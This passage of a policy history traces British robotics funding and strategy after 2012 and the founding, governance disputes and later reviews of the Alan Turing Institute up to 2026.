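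The committee asked the government what had become of Clark's promise. The business department, which Clark had returned to lead as Business Secretary, replied that "things have moved on since then". It said it now had an official in charge of robotics and a cross-government meeting of senior officials, and would use its forthcoming industrial strategy to make progress. The committee still called for a council "without further delay".

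Coordination had improved somewhat without one. In 2015 *Science landscape seminar*, a UK government report for the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, found that fragmentation had fallen over the previous two years. It partly credited the special interest group, whose membership had grown from under a hundred to more than 870. That June EPSRC launched a network for university robotics, which Imperial College London described as the first national coordination of the field. But in 2016 the research councils told the committee that Britain had "isolated pockets of excellence" and lacked the critical mass to join them up.

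The other weakness was funding. The Council for Science and Technology calculated in 2015 that 80 per cent of funding for British robotics research came from the European Union. That share looks high beside Clark's figures of a little over €80 million from the EU's last seven-year programme and £40 million in the current EPSRC portfolio, although the two sources may have counted different things. By either measure, the field depended heavily on EU money, which the June 2016 vote to leave the EU put in doubt.

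### Robots for extreme environments

The largest sum came three years after Willetts left the post. In November 2017 ministers announced awards from a £93 million programme for robotics and AI in extreme environments (National Oceanography Centre, 2017), more than two and a half times the £35 million of 2013. The programme covered offshore energy, nuclear energy, space and deep mining, and was funded by the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which Theresa May's government created. One award went to the National Oceanography Centre to develop sensors that measure nutrients in seawater from autonomous vehicles.

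The government had made no formal commitment to *RAS 2020*, but it was now paying for nuclear and undersea work, two of the niches the group had chosen. No one has shown that ministers took the idea from the strategy, and the nuclear industry had its own reasons to want robots. Sellafield Ltd was a partner in EPSRC's projects as early as May 2012. But the group had kept making the case, and Buckingham had by then moved to the UK Atomic Energy Authority to run a robotics centre. In a UKAEA statement, he welcomed both the money and a House of Lords recommendation to set up a robotics council, which had been proposed before.

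Ministers finally appointed an expert body, the Robotics Growth Partnership, in July 2019. Lane was one of its two chairs and Buckingham was a member. Unlike Willetts's councils, it had no minister as chair.

### Robot numbers, then and now

In February 2025 the Robotics Growth Partnership published a ten-year plan, *Smart Machines Strategy 2035*. Like *RAS 2020*, it was independent advice to the government. The partnership cited figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, that put Britain at 101 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 2020. Japan had 390, the United States 255, Italy 224 and Slovakia 175.

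Britain's use of robots grew by less than the apparent fourfold rise since Willetts's pamphlet. His figure of 25 left out car-making, which uses robots far more heavily than most industries, while the later figure includes it. A figure for 2013 that included car factories would have been higher than 25, but how much higher cannot be worked out from these numbers. The comparison between countries in 2020 is safer, and it shows that Britain had less than half as many robots per worker as Italy.

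Robot density is a fair test of the problem that Willetts described, but new companies and investment are better tests of *RAS 2020*, which deliberately had a different focus. The partnership reported that at least £600 million of public and private money had gone into the sector since 2014, that clusters had formed in cities including Bristol, Edinburgh and Oxford, and that venture and corporate investment had risen tenfold. CMR Surgical, which makes surgical robots, and Wayve, which develops AI for driverless cars, had each raised more than £500 million.

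Lane and Buckingham were assessing the results of their own strategy, and they were generous in what they credited to it. Their list of successful new businesses includes the online grocer Ocado, which was founded in 2000, long before the strategy. They did not trace Wayve or CMR Surgical to any particular grant or recommendation. Funding for doctoral training and university laboratories probably helped such companies find staff, but investors around the world were also putting money into robotics and AI in those years.

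The partnership was much harsher about the state of the field as a whole. It found "fragmentation and silos", cautious managers who doubted that robots would pay for themselves, and start-ups that struggled to raise money to grow. Willetts had described the scattered effort and slow adoption twelve years earlier. The partnership now wanted an Office for Smart Machines inside government, which would use public purchasing to create demand. In *Response to the Smart Machines Strategy 2035* (2025), published on the same day as the strategy, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, thanked the partnership for an "ambitious and comprehensive vision" and called robotics an important technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* went further than the partnership and said that Britain had failed to produce a national robotics strategy at all, which is true if expert proposals are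 not counted as national strategies.

Willetts called the 2012 meeting, made robotics a priority and won the £35 million from Osborne as part of the wider package. EPSRC ran the equipment competition and paid for the doctoral centres. The Technology Strategy Board founded the special interest group, and Lane, Buckingham and their colleagues wrote the strategy. Clark accepted a leadership council, but the Conservative government elected in 2015 did not pursue it. The £93 million for extreme environments came from May's government.

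## The founding of the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute began with a letter from advisers directly to the Prime Minister, whereas in computing and robotics Willetts called experts together and used their advice to ask the Treasury for money. On 7 June 2013 the Council for Science and Technology (CST) sent David Cameron *The Age of Algorithms*, a five-page letter proposing a national centre for algorithms and data science. It suggested naming the centre after Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker. Mark Walport, the government's new chief scientific adviser, and Nancy Rothwell, who ran the University of Manchester, signed the letter as the council's co-chairs.

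### The gap the council saw

An algorithm is a set of instructions and calculations, such as the one a search engine uses to find a page. The council expected the amount of available data to grow more than tenfold within five years. Most of it would be speech, text and video, which do not fit neatly into a database and need new methods of analysis. The council thought the economic benefits would go mainly to whoever developed those methods, and that Britain's share would depend on having enough skilled people.

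Five of its six recommendations were therefore about education. They covered computing teachers, mathematics courses after the age of 16, a public campaign modelled on the BBC's computer literacy project of the 1980s, new university courses in data science, and a check after about three years on whether universities and business had responded.

The sixth was the national centre. The government was already backing three related bodies. The Open Data Institute had £10 million to encourage small companies to build products from government data (The Register, *Shoreditch a hub of 'exciting innovation', says science minister*, 2012). The Connected Digital Economy Catapult, a technology centre shared with business, supported digital start-ups. The Hartree Centre used its supercomputers for large models and simulations. The council welcomed all three but still saw a gap in joint research by universities,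 companies and public bodies on advanced computing and algorithms.

The centre would bring together researchers from industry and universities on work with practical uses, and attract leading figures from abroad. It would also train senior managers from business and the public services, and advise policymakers on the wider implications of algorithms. The council wanted a public–private partnership, but proposed no budget or location and did not settle who would govern it.

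The council based its case on economic growth and more efficient public services. It did not use the term "artificial intelligence" or mention defence, and it referred to machine learning only once, as an existing subject that new degree courses might draw on. It sent copies of the letter to eight people, including Osborne, Cable and Willetts.

### From the letter to the Budget

According to a government case study, *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026), the Government Office for Science then consulted academics and business leaders as it turned the recommendation into a plan and a budget bid. The case study gets some details wrong. It gives the letter 12 recommendations instead of six, and describes the institute as opening in 2015 as a centre for artificial intelligence, which became part of its remit only later. Its account of the bid is still plausible,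 because Walport led both the office and the council.

Osborne announced the institute in his Budget on 19 March 2014, nine months after the letter. The council's choice of name probably made the project more attractive to Osborne. Turing had lived in what became Osborne's constituency, and Osborne had spoken about him in his first speech as an MP, as he reminded the Commons in remarks quoted in the BBC's *Alan Turing Institute to be set up to research big data*. Turing had also received a posthumous royal pardon, three months before the Budget, for his 1952 conviction for homosexual activity.

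The government promised the institute £42 million over five years, slightly less than the cost of the ARCHER supercomputer. This came to £8.4 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the £4.6 billion ring-fenced science budget. The official announcement, *Plans for world class research centre in the UK*, cited an estimate that the market for big data could add £216 billion to the economy and create 58,000 jobs before 2017. The institute did not open until 2015, so it could have contributed very little of this.

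The £42 million was part of a £222 million package for science (Royal Society, 2014). The largest part, £106 million, went to centres for doctoral training. The rest paid for the Turing Institute (big data), cell therapy manufacturing (regenerative medicine) and a graphene centre (advanced materials). All three fields were among the eight technologies on Willetts's list, which was evidently still influencing what the Treasury funded a year after he published it.

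### The evidence for Willetts's part

Willetts made the general argument before the council did. In May 2012 he told an audience at a Google event that future research would rely heavily on mining public sector data. In his January 2013 pamphlet, five months before the council's letter, he named "the algorithms needed to handle diverse large data-sets" as a British strength. Both remarks helped to make the government receptive to a proposal for an institute, though neither proposed one.

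Willetts received a copy of the letter, but his recorded role after that was small. When Osborne announced the money, Willetts supplied a supporting quotation calling the institute "a fitting tribute to Alan Turing". According to Silicon UK's *Osborne Announces £42m Alan Turing Institute For Big Data* (2014), Willetts's department would provide the funding and the institute's board would report to him as science minister.

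Willetts does not mention the Alan Turing Institute in his 2023 retrospective on the eight technologies, although he mentions the Hartree Centre and lists the Henry Royce Institute for advanced materials, which the government also announced in 2014. He argues that institutions last longer than programmes and that sceptical ministers come to value the ones that survive their first few years. The Turing Institute would have been an obvious example. Willetts claims credit elsewhere in the pamphlet, so the omission suggests that he did not regard the institute as one of his own projects.

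Alan Wilson was one of four outside specialists who advised the council on its letter, and he later became the institute's chief executive, so he might have been expected to remember any larger role Willetts played. His praise for Willetts and Walport in Times Higher Education's *Interview with Sir Alan Wilson* was for their support of the arts and humanities, whose research council Wilson had chaired.

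On this evidence, Willetts supported an idea that came from others. He may have done more in private. The Government Office for Science was part of BIS, so he probably saw the bid, and he was experienced at helping such requests through the Treasury. But this is a guess based on how he usually worked, and the official accounts credit the council and the Government Office for Science.

### A site in London and five universities

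Willetts left office in July 2014, before the institute had a location or any members. That month EPSRC invited universities to apply to join the founding group. The call quoted his successor, Greg Clark. New Electronics' *Invitation issued for universities to join Alan Turing Institute* described Clark as "newly appointed". More than 20 universities had applied by December.

EPSRC chose the site first. On 4 December Osborne announced that the headquarters would be at the British Library in London, among the museums, universities and research bodies around King's Cross. *New Turing Institute at London's Knowledge Quarter announced by Chancellor* also promised "spurs" in universities around the country, so that the benefits would reach "our great northern cities". On 28 January 2015 Cable named the five founding universities, none of which was in the north of England: Cambridge, Edinburgh,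 Oxford, University College London and Warwick.

Each university agreed to pay £5 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing*. Their combined £25 million was 37 per cent of the founding money, and the government provided the other £42 million. The size of the universities' share helps to explain why they received so much control.

### What the founding design settled

The institute became a charity and a company, with a board of trustees and a joint venture agreement between its members. The agreement involved the trustees in operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, according to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a five-yearly assessment by an independent panel.

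The institute differed from both earlier plans. The council had asked for a public–private partnership, and in December 2014 the government still expected that companies and charities might join. However, the founding members were all universities, apart from EPSRC. Companies and charities came in later as partners on particular programmes, such as the £10 million that the Lloyd's Register Foundation gave for research on engineering data. The institute also did not become a body whose board answered mainly to the science minister. It received public money through EPSRC, and the universities had a strong say in its work.

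The founders gave the institute a broad subject. When Vince Cable named the universities, the University of Cambridge described the institute's field as advanced mathematics, computer science, algorithms and big data. In 2017 the institute added artificial intelligence to its remit after a government recommendation. It thus became the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, with a structure that five universities had agreed for data science.

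Nick Jennings, who chaired the panel that examined the institute's results in 2023, knew the original idea well because he, like Wilson, had advised the council on its 2013 letter. The panel praised much of the institute's work. The institute had worked with Britain's air traffic control service on an AI system that controlled a section of airspace in live trials. It had also forecast sea ice six months ahead with 2,000 times less computing than traditional methods. The panel thought that no university and few companies could match its team of research software engineers. Companies and overseas partners liked being able to reach academics at several universities through one place, which was close to what the council had wanted.

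The panel was much less happy with the governance. Vetoes had made decisions slow and difficult, and the panel saw a risk that the founding universities' views would outweigh everyone else's. Those universities no longer contributed core funding, the money for running the institute, so the panel found their position hard to justify. Some academics outside the institute regarded it as a competitor for grants, and some thought a single university could have done its research. Others told the panel the opposite. The panel could not settle the matter, partly because nobody had agreed what a "national institute" was supposed to do.

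The panel also struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core grant, and auditors gave only "limited assurance" about its use of research funding. EPSRC was partly to blame. It had recently been giving the institute core funding one year at a time, which the panel said had prevented long-term planning.

These findings count against the joint venture more than against the idea of a national centre. The panel wanted public funding to continue, at no less than £15 million a year, if the institute changed its governance and produced a clearer strategy, a business plan and a financial plan. The founding universities agreed to a new constitution, and in spring 2024 EPSRC awarded £100 million over five years, as The Alan Turing Institute (2024) reported. At £20 million a year, this was more than twice the government's original annual contribution, without adjusting for inflation.

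### Defence and the argument over control

The argument over the institute continued under its new constitution. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The same month Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, wrote to the institute's board asking it to focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Staff alleged that he had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding.

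The institute agreed in August to "step up" its defence work. Its leaders also defended its separate existence, promising innovation on a scale that individual universities could not achieve (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). By early September, the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case after staff complained about governance and the internal culture, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, had announced that she would leave (Civil Society, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*, 2025).

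Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament later that month that the institute still needed to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). His complaint was partly about the founding design, since an institute run by several universities, with a remit covering all of data science, was always likely to support many kinds of research. But the breadth was also deliberate, because the council had wanted methods that could serve the entire economy, citing Formula One racing techniques that could help doctors monitor very sick children.

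Critics of the change feared that research ministers valued less would suffer. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reported that the institute's leaders had told staff that work on health and the environment might continue with money from outside government, but had then said that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. Ministers maintained that the institute was independent. It was legally a charity with its own trustees, but its reliance on public core funding gave ministers a strong influence over it, even without the formal reporting line that the government had planned in 2014.

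UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that now oversees the research councils, published another review of the institute in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* acknowledged "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but called the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also asked for outside scientific advice, wider representation on the board and an agreed way of measuring value for money. UKRI gave the institute and its incoming chief executive until September to produce a plan.

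By October the institute had not narrowed its stated focus that far. The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* listed its main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, but not health, one of the three priorities in its 2023 strategy. The same page advertised for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling", a subject far from the big data projects of 2014. On 30 November Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers now saw "positive progress" on value for money and thought the institute was on the right trajectory.

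The council proposed the institute, and Walport's office prepared the bid. Osborne approved and announced the £42 million. EPSRC chose the site and ran the competition for partners, and Cable named the winners. The five universities added their own money and agreed with EPSRC how to run the institute. Willetts had helped to make big data a government priority and publicly backed the plan, but he left office before the others decided where the institute would be and who would control it.
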